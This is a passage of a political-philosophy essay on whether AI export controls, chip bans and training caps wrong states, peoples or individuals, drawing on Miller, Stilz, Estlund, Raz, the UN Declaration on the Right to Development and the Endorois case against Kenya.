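The argument from national choices is harder to apply when the rules change after the choices are made. Suppose that in 2015 an African government spent its money on roads and clinics instead of computing, and the country now has no AI industry. Akhtar (2009), in *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, explains that Miller separates outcome responsibility, for the results of one's own decisions, from remedial responsibility, the duty to put something right. Remedial responsibility can fall on a party that caused the problem, benefited from it or can fix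 it.

A man who puts off buying a house until prices have doubled has made a bad bet. If the town then bars everyone who doesn't already own a house from buying one, his delay explains why the rule hurts him, but the town is still responsible for the rule. Similarly, suppose a country would have needed eight years to train enough engineers to run its own AI systems, and a chip ban makes it fifteen. The country's past choices may account for the first eight years, or for only some of them if debt or colonial rule had left it few options. The other seven result from someone else's decision.

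The country was at most careless if it failed to foresee the controls, even though Washington was already arguing about selling a supercomputer to India in the 1980s. That carelessness would not cancel its claim to redress, just as a thief still has to return the purse of a woman who walked through a park she knew was full of thieves.

The answer changes if the new rule is justified. After a bad fire, a town may require slate roofs, and people who build late will have to pay for slate although their neighbours used cheap thatch. They can't fairly object to the rule itself, but they can object if their neighbours may keep the thatch forever. A training cap would invite the same objection if it stopped latecomers but let established companies go on selling the large models they had already trained. On Miller's account, having benefited from the looser rules can give those companies and their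 countries a remedial responsibility, perhaps to share access or profits.

Even if Kenya is responsible for being late, it doesn't follow that each of its citizens is. Miller thinks that a nation's members can share responsibility because they are like-minded, or because they take part in a common practice and benefit from it. Akhtar doubts that people in a nation-state are like-minded enough. The farmer near Kitale may not fit either description, if nobody asked her about computing budgets and she gained nothing from the alternatives.

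### National claims in the diplomacy of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Both aims concern America's position among other states. Some foreign nations and their poor may benefit, but they are not the intended beneficiaries.

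The "trusted partners" that the G7 discussed in June 2026 would also be states, so a poor Malawian could expect to gain only if his government qualified. Duties to compatriots can't justify favoring trusted partners over other states. Miller's argument might support putting Americans ahead of Kenyans, but it gives Americans no reason to put the Japanese ahead of Kenyans, because Americans share a nation with neither. Someone defending the preference for trusted partners would have to appeal to security or to promises between allies.

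Stan reported that, as the G7 summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation. The invitation was more inclusive than a list of partners, but it still went to states. According to Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Beijing was offering developing countries training and infrastructure in Shanghai a month later, while seeking more influence over global rules. Training could help a country run its own systems, but infrastructure could tie it to Chinese suppliers for years.

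At the same conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, warned against regulating "at the very beginning". He said nations first had to be able to seize the opportunities and take part in the global AI economy. He argued on behalf of nations and didn't mention their poor separately. He added that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China, so his idea of self-rule allows for foreign partners. Competing offers from such partners might even help weaker countries. Miller suggests that their best hope may be a world where rich blocs compete on roughly equal terms and check one another's power over everyone else.

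Governments that want control over their own AI often call it "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from a domestic data center to a model trained from scratch. In April 2025, the Indian government chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a large language model fluent in Indian languages. That is a claim on behalf of a nation, but the model could also serve poor people who speak no English if it handles their language well and works on their phones. The same month, African governments meeting in Kigali backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI. They spoke for a whole continent, but a household in Malawi will benefit only if somebody spends part of the money on things it can use.

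Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. "The rest of the world" could mean other countries' governments or their people, who may also have little say in their own countries.

### Who gains from sovereign AI

A cosmopolitan has good reason to be suspicious of a minister's speech calling for sovereign AI. The minister may want a service that answers farmers in their own languages, but he could give the same speech if he wanted a contract for a relative and a chatbot that won't discuss corruption.

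National projects can also serve a majority at the expense of everyone else. If Turkey built a national model that handled only Turkish well and made its schools use it, Kurdish pupils might be better off with an American one. Miller can answer this objection because he defends national communities only if their identity is open to debate and revision and all sections of the community have adequate opportunities to contribute. A government that chose its AI in secret, or ignored its minorities, wouldn't meet these conditions and couldn't claim to speak for the nation.

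The suspicion also applies to countries that impose restrictions. An official may defend a chip ban as putting Americans first when most of the gain goes to the shareholders of a few companies, some of whom aren't American. Miller values national solidarity partly because it promotes social justice at home, so his argument gives little support to a policy that does nothing for low-paid American workers.

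But an elite can gain without ordinary people losing. The owner of a phone network may get rich from a mast that also lets a farmer call a vet. Self-rule also matters to ordinary people, as cosmopolitans accept, and the poor may have the most at stake. A rich family that dislikes the AI tutor in the public schools can pay for a different one, while a poor family has to accept whatever the school uses.

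One way to tell whether a project belongs to the nation or to its elite is how openly the government discusses the cost. Suppose a national computing cluster costs as much as connecting 300,000 homes to the electricity grid. If voters know this and still want the cluster, it is hard to dismiss the project as the elite's, though the families in those homes might be outvoted. If the government never publishes the figure, people have good reason to wonder whether they are paying for the nation's sovereignty or the elite's.

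## Who holds the right to development

The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development gives rights to individuals, to peoples and, less clearly, to states, so all three could invoke it against the same AI restriction and ask for different things. It gives Kenyans some grounds to complain about other countries' AI restrictions. Under the Declaration, states should also make development policy with the "active, free and meaningful participation" of their people, so a government that hides the cost of its computing cluster may be falling short of that standard.

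### What the Declaration gives to each party

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 146 votes to 1, with eight abstentions. The United States cast the vote against, according to the legal scholar Subedi in *Declaration on the Right to Development*. Subedi also notes that the Declaration isn't legally binding.

Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) entitles "every human person and all peoples" to participate in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. It also includes the right of peoples to self-determination. Article 2 makes the human person the "central subject" of development. The preamble calls equality of opportunity for development "a prerogative both of nations and of individuals who make up nations". (None of the ten articles defines a people.)

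Article 2 also gives states "the right and the duty" to formulate national development policies. Having both makes sense if the duty and the right concern different parties. A government has a duty to its population to make policy and a right against outsiders who would stop it, just as a mother may have a duty to her son to choose a school for him and a right against neighbours who try to choose it for her.

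The state's right comes with the conditions that its policies aim to improve the well-being of "the entire population and of all individuals", and that these people take part in development and share fairly in the benefits. The words "all individuals" matter because a policy could raise average well-being while making a tenth of the population poorer.

Article 3 gives states the main responsibility for creating conditions favourable to development, at home and internationally, and a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. Subedi quotes a UN task force that took this responsibility to cover policies that affect people outside a state's jurisdiction, as export controls do.

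### Three complaints about the same chip ban

Suppose the United States permanently banned the sale of AI chips to Kenya, including small purchases by ministries and universities.

The Kenyan government could complain that the ban interferes with its right to make development policy. It would need to show that it had a policy that depended on the chips, and that neither another supplier nor rented computing power could replace them. It would also need some evidence about people, to show that the policy met the conditions in Article 2. A cluster for reading hospital scans probably would meet them if the public had a say in it, but a cluster for spying on the opposition wouldn't.

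Kenya's right to formulate policy would be worth little if other countries could make every policy unworkable, so it would be too literal for Washington to answer that Kenya is still free to formulate any policy it likes. But the right can't require other countries to sell whatever a policy calls for. The Declaration doesn't settle how much interference is too much.

A complaint on behalf of a people would need evidence about what its members had lost together. Swahili speakers, for example, might show that the ban had ended a project to build a model in their language, and that nobody had consulted them. Higher incomes wouldn't answer this complaint. It would be hard to decide who could bring it, though, because Swahili speakers live in several countries and may not think of themselves as one people.

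Individuals could complain too, but the strength of their complaints would depend on which part of Article 1 they relied on. The farmer near Kitale would probably say that she could no longer *enjoy* some benefit of development. She would need records of what her app could do before and after the ban, and some reason to think the ban caused the difference. An engineer in Nairobi could say that the ban stopped her from *contributing*, even if she had as many AI services as before. Cheap access to American models might satisfy the farmer without restoring the engineer's work.

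The United States could cite the Declaration in its own defence, because under Article 7 states should promote international peace and security. It would then need evidence that chips sold to Kenya were dangerous, which would be difficult to provide if the buyer were a university that wanted a few hundred processors.

### The Endorois case against Kenya

Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, gives all peoples a right to their economic, social and cultural development and requires states to ensure that they can exercise it. The article does not name individuals or states as holders of the right. Unlike the UN Declaration on the Right to Development, the Charter binds the countries that have joined it, including Kenya.

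The best-known case under Article 22 concerns the Endorois, a community of about 60,000 people (Corruption Watch, 2022) who had grazed their animals around Lake Bogoria in the Rift Valley for centuries. In the 1970s, the Kenyan government removed them to create a game reserve. After they lost a case in the Kenyan High Court, two organisations complained on their behalf to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the Charter. In *Centre for Minority Rights Development v Kenya* (2009), the complainants alleged that the government had forced the Endorois off their ancestral land without proper consultation or adequate compensation.

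Kenya disputed that the Endorois were a distinct community. It also argued that communities in a democracy should contribute to the well-being of society at large, not only to their own. The second argument is serious because a game reserve can earn money for the whole country, and most Kenyans are not Endorois.

The Commission rejected both arguments. It held that the right to development covers the process as well as the result, and that a state breaches it by failing on either. Kenya had failed on both, because officials presented the reserve to the Endorois as already decided, and the community received neither adequate compensation nor a fair share of the benefits. So even if the reserve had made Kenya richer, the government would still have breached the Endorois' right.

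The Commission recommended that Kenya recognise the Endorois' ownership of their land, return it, pay compensation and give them a share of the reserve's royalties and jobs, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. By 2023, Kenya had carried out only some of these recommendations, according to the encyclopedia article *Endorois case*.

The Commission's decisions are formally recommendations, but judgments of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights are binding. In a later case, the Court ordered Kenya to compensate the Ogiek, a people of the Mau Forest, for violations that included their right to development. The award totaled about 158 million shillings for lost property and moral harm (Newsline). In December 2025, the Court found that Kenya had not complied (African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2025). Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable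 authority*, calls this the Court's first compliance decision.

These cases show why a government's complaint about an AI restriction may differ from its people's. Suppose the United States lifted the chip ban and Kenya built a data center beside Lake Bogoria, where hot springs could help power it. The government would have what it wanted, but if it hadn't consulted the Endorois, they would have a new complaint against it. Or Kenya might agree not to contest the ban in return for better terms on its flower exports. The Endorois might then lose a useful health service without anyone raising the matter with the United States.

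But a state can sometimes bring a case for a people. In 2003, the Commission decided a complaint by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda, whose troops had occupied its eastern provinces. It found breaches of several articles of the Charter, including Article 22. The right under that article belonged to the Congolese people, although their state made the complaint. Kenya couldn't use the same procedure against the United States, because the United States isn't a party to the Charter.

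### A human right or a claim of states in disguise

The history of the right to development gives some reason for suspicion. Subedi explains that UN debates in the 1950s and 1960s were about the right of *states* to develop without outside interference. In 1972, the Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye proposed development as a human right. Subedi thinks the UN Declaration on the Right to Development can be read as giving the right to states too, although on the whole it gives the right to individuals and makes states the main duty-bearers.

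The political scientist Jack Donnelly attacked the idea of a right to development in 1985, a year before the General Assembly adopted the Declaration. He argued that people have human rights simply because they are human, so a state or a people can't hold one. He also thought the legal texts cited by the right's supporters didn't establish it, and he feared that repressive governments would use it as an excuse to put development before their citizens' freedom.

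Under the preamble to the UN Declaration on the Right to Development, promoting some human rights can't justify denying others. But officials can still talk as if development came first. China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026) reports that, at an event for the Declaration's 40th anniversary, a Chinese diplomat said that without development "there would be no human rights to speak of".

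The economist Arjun Sengupta, who became the UN's independent expert on the subject, defended the right as a right to a process in which all human rights improve together. He represented it as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers:

D = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Each r measures how far people enjoy a particular right, such as the right to food, health, schooling or free speech. Sengupta also included economic growth in the list, as long as it was consistent with the rights. D improves only if at least one r rises and none falls, so a government can't defend censorship by pointing to higher incomes.

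The rule is so strict that a government that took it literally could hardly change anything. If a training cap protected hospitals from attacks but left pupils with slightly worse tutors, health would rise and schooling would fall, so D wouldn't improve, even if the cap saved thousands of lives. It seems more sensible to treat the rule as a warning against hiding losses in an average than as a complete test of policy.

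Donnelly's side can also ask what the right to development adds, since a pupil can already appeal to the right to education if a restriction damages her schooling. Sengupta answers that people are entitled to a say in how development happens, as well as to its separate benefits. In the Endorois case, the Commission drew on his point that a state doesn't achieve development just by supplying houses, because people must be free to choose where to live.

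But the Commission also found that Kenya had violated the community's rights to property, culture, religion and natural resources. Those violations might have justified much of the same remedy without Article 22. Kamga credits the decision with clarifying how much participation the right to development requires and how to enforce the right in court, which the Commission's earlier cases had not done. The case is good evidence that a collective right need not really belong to the state, since the state was the defendant, but it is weaker evidence that the Endorois would have won much less without Article 22.

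### The right to share in scientific progress

A simpler right may be enough for many individual complaints about AI. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The farmer near Kitale could appeal to it by showing only that a restriction had cut her off from a useful product of science. She would not need to show that she belongs to a people or that her government has a development policy.

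The Universal Declaration isn't a treaty, but Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made the right to benefit from science binding on the countries that ratified the covenant. China has ratified it, but the United States signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, so the farmer would have a weaker legal argument against Washington than against Beijing. Even a binding right wouldn't necessarily entitle her to the newest model, especially if an older one could identify the disease in her maize just as well.

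In 2020, the UN committee that oversees the covenant interpreted the right as including participation in science as well as the use of finished products. That reading would help a Kenyan researcher who couldn't get processors for her experiments, but it would do much less for the Kenyan state. If foreign companies served every Kenyan well and Kenyan scientists could work freely on rented machines, it's hard to see what complaint would remain under Article 15. The government might still say that Kenya had lost control of its own development, but it would have to base that claim on another right.

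### The draft covenant and the UN's work on AI

Supporters of the right to development want a binding treaty on it too. Zamir Akram, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the UN working group on the right, submitted the final text in *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (2023), and the Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly that autumn. In *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, Mussi (2026) considers the draft a major step forward because it would give individuals and peoples a binding right, but finds that it still relies on abstract and aspirational language.

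Mihir Kanade, the draft treaty's lead drafter, explained at a United Nations session in April 2026 that it combines the usual model, in which human beings hold rights and states have duties, with obligations that states owe one another. A state could therefore accuse another of breaking the treaty without holding the right to development. Kanade also described states' duties at three levels: towards people at home, towards people abroad whom a state's policies affect, and in joint action through international organisations. An American chip ban would come under the second level, and a training cap agreed by many countries under the third.

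Tadeg (2025), in *The prospect of an international binding treaty on the right to development*, thought the UN seemed closer than ever to adopting a covenant. Akram was more worried, and at the April session he urged states to adopt the text by the 40th anniversary, warning that reopening it could delay, dilute or derail it. Some governments don't want a treaty. A 2024 statement published by Global Policy Forum rejects a binding instrument and stresses that the individual is the right's active participant and beneficiary. China was still calling for progress on a convention in September 2026, according to *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026). The text is still a draft and is not legally binding.

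The UN's expert work on AI isn't binding either. The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, five independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council, has been preparing a study on AI, cultural rights and the right to development. The group's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, wrote the draft, which experts discussed in New York on April 22, 2026, according to *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* by the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had told the group in its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) that AI could advance human progress but also endanger the right to development.

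Another United Nations report, from 2025, examines how AI affects cultural rights, particularly artistic freedom. In June 2026, the High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* explains that the June report centres on due diligence, which means checking for possible harm to people's rights and acting to prevent it. An American official who followed this advice before signing an order like the one of June 2026 might have asked which foreign clinics used the models.

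Even if the General Assembly adopted the covenant, it would bind only the states that ratified it. The United States has opposed the right since 1986 and probably wouldn't ratify, but China might. If China and Kenya both ratified it and China's draft export list took effect, a Kenyan ministry that couldn't get permission to install a Chinese model might be able to cite the covenant against China.

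## Whether a state can be wronged in its own right

If a treaty allowed Kenya to bring a complaint against China over an AI model, Kenya would have a legal right. That wouldn't show that China could wrong Kenya morally, because lawmakers can give legal rights to almost anything, including companies and rivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* points out that a just and useful law can create moral rights as well as legal ones. For example, stealing what such a law assigns to someone wrongs them. But if no law forbids a restriction, a government that objects to it needs a claim that doesn't come from the law.

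Whether a state can be wronged in its own right depends on whether it can act, whether it can hold rights, and perhaps whether it matters for its own sake. Something can meet the first two conditions without the third, as a company seems to. A carmaker can recall a faulty model and own a factory that none of its shareholders owns. But if it closed and left everyone connected with it just as well off, few people would think anything had been lost.

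### What it takes for a state to act

According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group is an agent if it forms something like beliefs and desires, acts on those beliefs to satisfy those desires, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Kenya does this through its statistics office, budget and civil service. Ronzoni and Valentini think many existing states meet these conditions, though weak or failed ones may not. They add that a state is a moral agent if it can also understand moral reasons and act on them.

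A group can reach a position that most of its members reject, so a state's decisions can be more than the decisions of the people in charge. In this example, three ministers have agreed to buy a foreign AI model only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | No |
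| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the ministers vote only on the purchase, they will reject a model that most of them consider safe and most consider affordable. If they vote on safety and cost separately and follow the results, they will buy it, even though two of the three don't want it. In that case it makes sense to say that the cabinet decided to buy the model.

A robot could also meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency, but that alone wouldn't give it rights. They think rights also require the ability to take part in a system of obligations by making agreements, keeping them and holding others to theirs. States do this when they sign treaties.

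Other philosophers disagree about what a right is. On the choice theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, so only a party that can insist on the duty or waive it can have the right. A working state can do that, but the Kurds as a people can't unless they have some way of deciding together. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to put someone else under a duty. A baby can therefore have rights, and so perhaps can the Kurds, but it is less obvious that a state has interests apart from those of its people.

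Even a state with rights might not matter for its own sake. List and Pettit are normative individualists, so they would give groups only the rights that benefit individuals. The legal philosopher Miodrag Jovanović holds that some groups have a value that doesn't depend on their members' well-being, a view called value-collectivism. He applies this only to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups that exist before the law recognises them. He excludes bodies that the law creates, such as business corporations, so his view fits the Kurds much better than the Kenyan state.

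### Three accounts of a state's claims

Suppose the United States had promised in 1980 to consult Kenya before restricting exports. Most Kenyans alive today weren't born then, but the deaths of most of the people who were given the promise would be a poor excuse for breaking it.

The **corporate account** explains this easily because it holds that the right belongs to the state itself, which persists as its citizens come and go. Preda's *States' rights as group rights* notes that countries hold one another responsible for past deeds even after a change of constitution, which would make no sense unless the state had survived the change. It is harder for the account to explain how something that can't enjoy or suffer anything could have a moral complaint. Giving the state its own standing also risks letting it use its claims against its citizens.

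On the **collective account**, the right belongs to the members jointly, so it is "their" right rather than "its" right. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives three conditions for a right of this kind:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies putting someone else under a duty.
2. The interest is in a public good, and people have it because they belong to the group. What they have a right to is that good, for the sake of this shared interest. (A public good is available to everyone in the group, and one person's use leaves no less for the others.)
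3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. The safety of all its pedestrians may oblige the city to build a network of walkways, even though one pedestrian's safety may not. Similarly, the farmer near Kitale can't expect Washington to change its export rules just so that she can have a competent AI regulator in Nairobi, but more than 50 million Kenyans with the same interest might have a right to that change.

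Raz accepts that a collective right gets stronger as the group gets larger. India's claim to run its own AI policy would then be much stronger than Malawi's, which conflicts with the idea that states are equals. One could answer that a few million people are enough to establish the right and that more people don't strengthen it, but that would depart from Raz's view.

In *Group rights and shared interests* (2013), Preda raises a more basic objection. Adding up the interests of a city's cyclists may show that the city should build a cycle path, but it doesn't show that the cyclists hold a right together rather than one each. If the right did belong jointly to exactly those cyclists, then whenever somebody bought a bicycle, it would either disappear or leave out the newcomer. She concludes that a true group right must rest on an interest of the group itself, which leads back to the corporate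 account.

The problem with newcomers seems manageable. A choir keeps its booking of a hall when a tenor leaves, and we can explain why without treating the choir as something over and above its singers. The other half of the objection is harder to answer for goods that people can enjoy separately, such as a clinic's chatbot, than for self-rule, because no Kenyan could have a right to govern Kenya alone.

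On the **instrumental account**, a state can hold a right, but the right is justified only by how it protects individuals. Raz points out that journalists' right not to name their sources exists partly for the sake of the public. Similarly, a rule against overriding other countries' policies may prevent wars and keep decisions with officials whom voters can dismiss. This account doesn't require an explanation of what a state is, but it makes it hard to say who has been wronged when somebody breaks the rule without hurting anyone.

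### The Kantian claim against coercion

Immanuel Kant thought that people without a common legal order would each judge their own disputes, so nobody's rights would be secure. Others could therefore force them to join a state. But a rightly constituted state already provides that order, and an outsider who coerced it would put a private judgement above public law. Some of Kant's modern followers conclude that such a state has a right not to be coerced at all. On their view, a worldwide cap on AI training could bind Kenya only if Kenya chose to join, however good the reasons for the cap were.

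Ronzoni and Valentini reply that a state's rights have to be grounded in the rights of individuals and consistent with them. On their account, a state's standing must come from securing what people need to run their own lives, including the rule of law, security, a political voice and economic resources. It can't come from people's freedom to associate, as a chess club's can, because most people never chose their state. A state that fails to secure these things, or can do so only by oppressing outsiders, may lose its claim against coercion.

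A state must also be able to secure justice at home. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that tax competition and volatile financial markets have left many states unable to do this, and that it may therefore be permissible for international institutions to exercise some compulsion over them.

This condition could reward a country for weakening another. If chip controls left a government unable to run its own tax office, that government would have less standing to resist the next demand from the country that imposed the controls. Ronzoni and Valentini can avoid this result because they want shared institutions to make up for what states can no longer do, and they don't argue that strong states may give orders to weak ones. But their answer means that a state's weakness doesn't settle who, if anyone, may coerce it.

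### Estlund on families and states

Even if all rights must be justified to individuals, associations may also hold them. Estlund, in *Liberal Associationism and the Rights of States* (2013), argues that liberals can consistently give rights to associations as such. He accepts justificatory individualism, which requires rules to be justified to each person by that person's own reasons, but rejects substantive individualism, on which every right ultimately belongs to an individual.

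Estlund's example is a family called the Kazans, who have three grown children at home. The women do nearly all the housework and the parents shout, but nobody is abused or kept there by force. The town is considering a law that would punish families for living like this. Estlund thinks the town should leave the Kazans alone, although he agrees that some of them are treated unfairly.

Individuals in Rawls's original position could accept such a right. They would know that they might live in a household whose decisions they sometimes dislike, but they might still prefer to let households decide, within limits, because the alternative is a "hair trigger" that would let outsiders step in at any injustice.

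Nagel agrees that outsiders should often stay out, but thinks the rights of individuals to associate can explain why. Estlund answers with a story about the Kazans' daughter, Nan, and her neighbour Nell, both 22. Nan's father yells at each of them for coming home late. The police warn him to stop yelling at Nell but say they can't help Nan, though she would welcome it. Estlund suspects most people will think the police are right. The father's right to be left alone can't explain the difference, because he treats both women the same. Nor can any right of Nan's, because she has waived it. Estlund concludes that the right belongs to the family.

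An individualist could answer that police who entered homes over raised voices would usually make things worse, while stopping a man from shouting over a fence is easy. The rule protecting the family would then be justified by its effects. To rule out this explanation, one would have to imagine police who could help Nan without doing any harm, and ask whether they should still stay away. Many people would probably be less sure that they should.

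Estlund extends the argument to states. People are usually born into both families and states and find them hard to leave, but they often cooperate willingly. He sees no strong reason to think people care less about their nations than about their households. The right ends where a state violates its members' basic rights, and it doesn't cover what the state does to outsiders. It could protect a clumsy Kenyan policy on chatbots in schools, but not a training run in Nairobi that endangered people in Ohio.

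### Stilz on self-rule and Wellman's objection

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why colonial rule was wrong. Many colonial governments were brutal, but if that were the whole explanation, a well-run colony would have been acceptable, as some officials believed. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a commission to make sure colonial powers governed for the benefit of the people they ruled. Stilz thinks most people will find even benevolent colonialism objectionable, because people want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who receive the benefits.

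This is a serious problem for a purely instrumental account that counts only health, safety and income, but less of one if self-rule is also among the interests that the state's right protects.

In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), Stilz says a state has the right to rule the people who rightfully live on its territory when it protects their basic rights, respects those of outsiders and represents a shared political will. By this she means a widely held intention to govern together through common institutions, which people can have without sharing a culture or agreeing on policy. People in such a state can see its laws as partly their own rather than as the commands of an alien power.

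Miller objects that theories like this one can't define the "self" in self-determination without tacitly relying on existing political identities. It does seem hard to explain why Danes intend to govern themselves with other Danes without mentioning that they are Danes. In *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, Maguire (2024) openly relies on such ties, arguing that the relationship among co-nationals is valuable in itself and gives them a presumptive claim against interference. But a relationship among people can be valuable in itself, as friendship is, without the state being valuable in itself.

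Stilz also thinks that legitimate states have a right to do wrong, meaning a right against outside interference even when their decisions are unjust. Wellman disputes this in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021). In an earlier book with Andrew Altman (2009), he argued that legitimate states have a right to self-determination that can't be reduced to the rights of their citizens, but he doesn't think this right protects injustice. A man who spitefully refuses to lend his neighbour a ladder may be entitled to be left alone, because his refusal is mean but permissible. He has no such protection if he steals the neighbour's ladder.

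Stilz replies that outsiders should respect a legitimate procedure through which people govern themselves, even when it produces a bad decision. Similarly, a court's mistaken verdict normally stands until another court overturns it. Wellman answers that self-determination could at most protect a state's injustices against its own citizens, not its violations of outsiders' rights.

That last point seems right, and it matters more for countries that impose AI restrictions than for those that are subject to them. Kenya doesn't need a right to do wrong to run its own chatbot, because running one violates nobody's rights. But if an American chip ban violated Kenyans' rights, the US government couldn't defend it by saying American voters had chosen it.

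Even a legitimate state's claim can be outweighed. Stilz says that a group's claim to self-determination may be overridden if honouring it would lead to civil war, but that the claim doesn't disappear. Philosophers often say that such a claim is infringed, meaning that someone acts against it, but not violated, which would mean acting against it without a good enough reason. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard infringes the owner's claim and should pay for any damage. If a training cap were necessary to prevent a catastrophe, forcing it on Kenya might likewise be justified, but Kenya could still ask for something in return.

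### Four states whose policy outsiders override

In each of these cases, a health ministry plans to run its clinics' chatbot on its own computers. A foreign government blocks the sale of the computers until the ministry agrees to use a foreign company's service instead. The two services are equally good and cost the same, so patients neither gain nor lose. (Cases in which they gain raise a further problem, which the next section takes up.)

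**In the democratic case**, parliament chose the policy after an open debate. On the corporate account, the foreign government wrongs the state. On the collective account, it wrongs the citizens together, including those who voted against the policy, because they too shared in making the decision. One of them may be glad of the result, as Nan would have been, but she can't by herself waive a right she holds with all the other citizens.

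The instrumental account has more trouble, since nobody is worse off. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road at night breaks a good rule but has no obvious victim. An instrumentalist could say that citizens have an interest in making such decisions for themselves, whatever the result. But if that interest is enough for a complaint, the account is no longer very different from Stilz's.

The collective answer seems best because it identifies people who have lost control over a decision that was theirs to make, and it still allows their government to complain for them. The corporate account would probably lead to the same remedy, so a diplomat may not need to choose between the two.

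Suppose instead that a general seized power in a coup and chose the same policy. His government may be just as capable of action as a democratic one. Preda allows that a dictator's decision can count as the group's decision if a valid procedure gives him the authority to make it. But the general doesn't have that authority, because he broke the constitution to take power.

Most of the other views also give him little standing to complain. His government doesn't give people the political voice that Ronzoni and Valentini require, and it probably doesn't represent a shared political will. Estlund adds that if citizens have no duty to obey a government's decisions, it would be odd if outsiders had to respect them.

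The foreign government may still wrong the people. A thief who steals a car from another thief wrongs the owner, even though the owner wasn't driving it. The people had no say in the general's policy, but they have no say in the foreign one either, and a 20-year contract with the foreign company could bind them long after the general has gone. (Not every undemocratic state is like this one. Estlund would protect a country that consulted its people and respected their basic rights, even if it treated some of them unjustly.)

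**A failed state.** Militias now control most of the country, and the health ministry is a minister and four assistants in a hotel. The ministry can announce a policy but can't carry it out, so the state fails List and Pettit's test. A state doesn't fail the test merely because it lacks a cabinet. Preda mentions that Belgium kept its rights during a period without a government, and its courts and civil service kept working.

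On Preda's version of the choice theory, a population that can't make decisions together can't hold a right. On Raz's account it can, because his conditions concern people's interests and don't require them to be organised. This favours his account, since it would be strange if people lost their claim to their country's future just when they were least able to defend it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, but may not sell the patient's house. Similarly, outsiders might be justified in running a chatbot that clinics urgently needed, but they would wrong the people if they used the collapse to take the country's health records or commit its clinics to one supplier for decades.

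**A state dissolved by consent.** The citizens of a federation vote almost unanimously to split it into two countries, both able to govern themselves well. Stilz thinks there is often a moral right to separate in cases like this, even if nobody has suffered an injustice. If the foreign government refused to sell computers to the clinics unless the federation stayed together, it would wrong the citizens who voted to separate. On the corporate account, it would also wrong the federation itself. After the split, the federation could no longer be wronged, but the two new states might inherit its claims over, for example, an unpaid debt or a broken promise.

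The split is also a good test of whether a state matters for its own sake. If it does, something of value is lost when the federation ends, even if every citizen wanted the split and is just as well off after it. That is hard to believe. Some citizens may miss the old federation, but that is a loss to them rather than to the state.

A value-collectivist could reply that the citizens' wishes merely outweighed the loss, and this is hard to disprove. The reply is more plausible for peoples than for states. Many of us would regret the loss of a language even if its last speakers had happily switched to another, but few would feel the same about a state institution such as a customs service.

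## Restrictions that wrong a state and benefit its citizens

Suppose a foreign government stops a health ministry from running its clinics' chatbot on the ministry's own computers, and a foreign service replaces it. If the service is no better, the ministry has a fairly clear complaint. But if the service detects early signs of pneumonia that the ministry's model would have missed, and this saves several hundred children, many people would find it hard to keep complaining on the state's behalf.

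### The argument in five steps

Someone who thinks the state still has a complaint could argue like this:

1. A legitimate state has a claim to set its own technology policy, and to a say in rules that bind it.
2. A restriction imposed without the state's consent infringes that claim.
3. The claim does not depend on whether the state's citizens gain.
4. Nothing sufficiently justifies infringing the claim.
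5. So the restriction wrongs the state, even if its citizens are better off.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because infringing a claim without sufficient justification violates it. But a critic could reject premise 3 by arguing that the claim disappears when citizens gain. Or the critic could accept premise 3 and reject premise 4 by arguing that the citizens' gain is sufficient justification for infringing the claim.

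Premise 1 contains two claims, which apply to different restrictions. Under a worldwide training cap, Kenya would have to inspect its own data centers and prosecute its own engineers, so the cap would bind it. An American chip control binds American sellers. It also affects Kenya, but a right to a say in every rule that affects a country would be very broad. Kenya's tax on imported cars affects Japan, and hardly anyone thinks the Japanese government should vote on it. An objection to chip controls therefore has to rely mainly on the claim to set policy.

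A state can set its own policy without being self-sufficient, by choosing among foreign suppliers. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they needn't depend on the United States or China.

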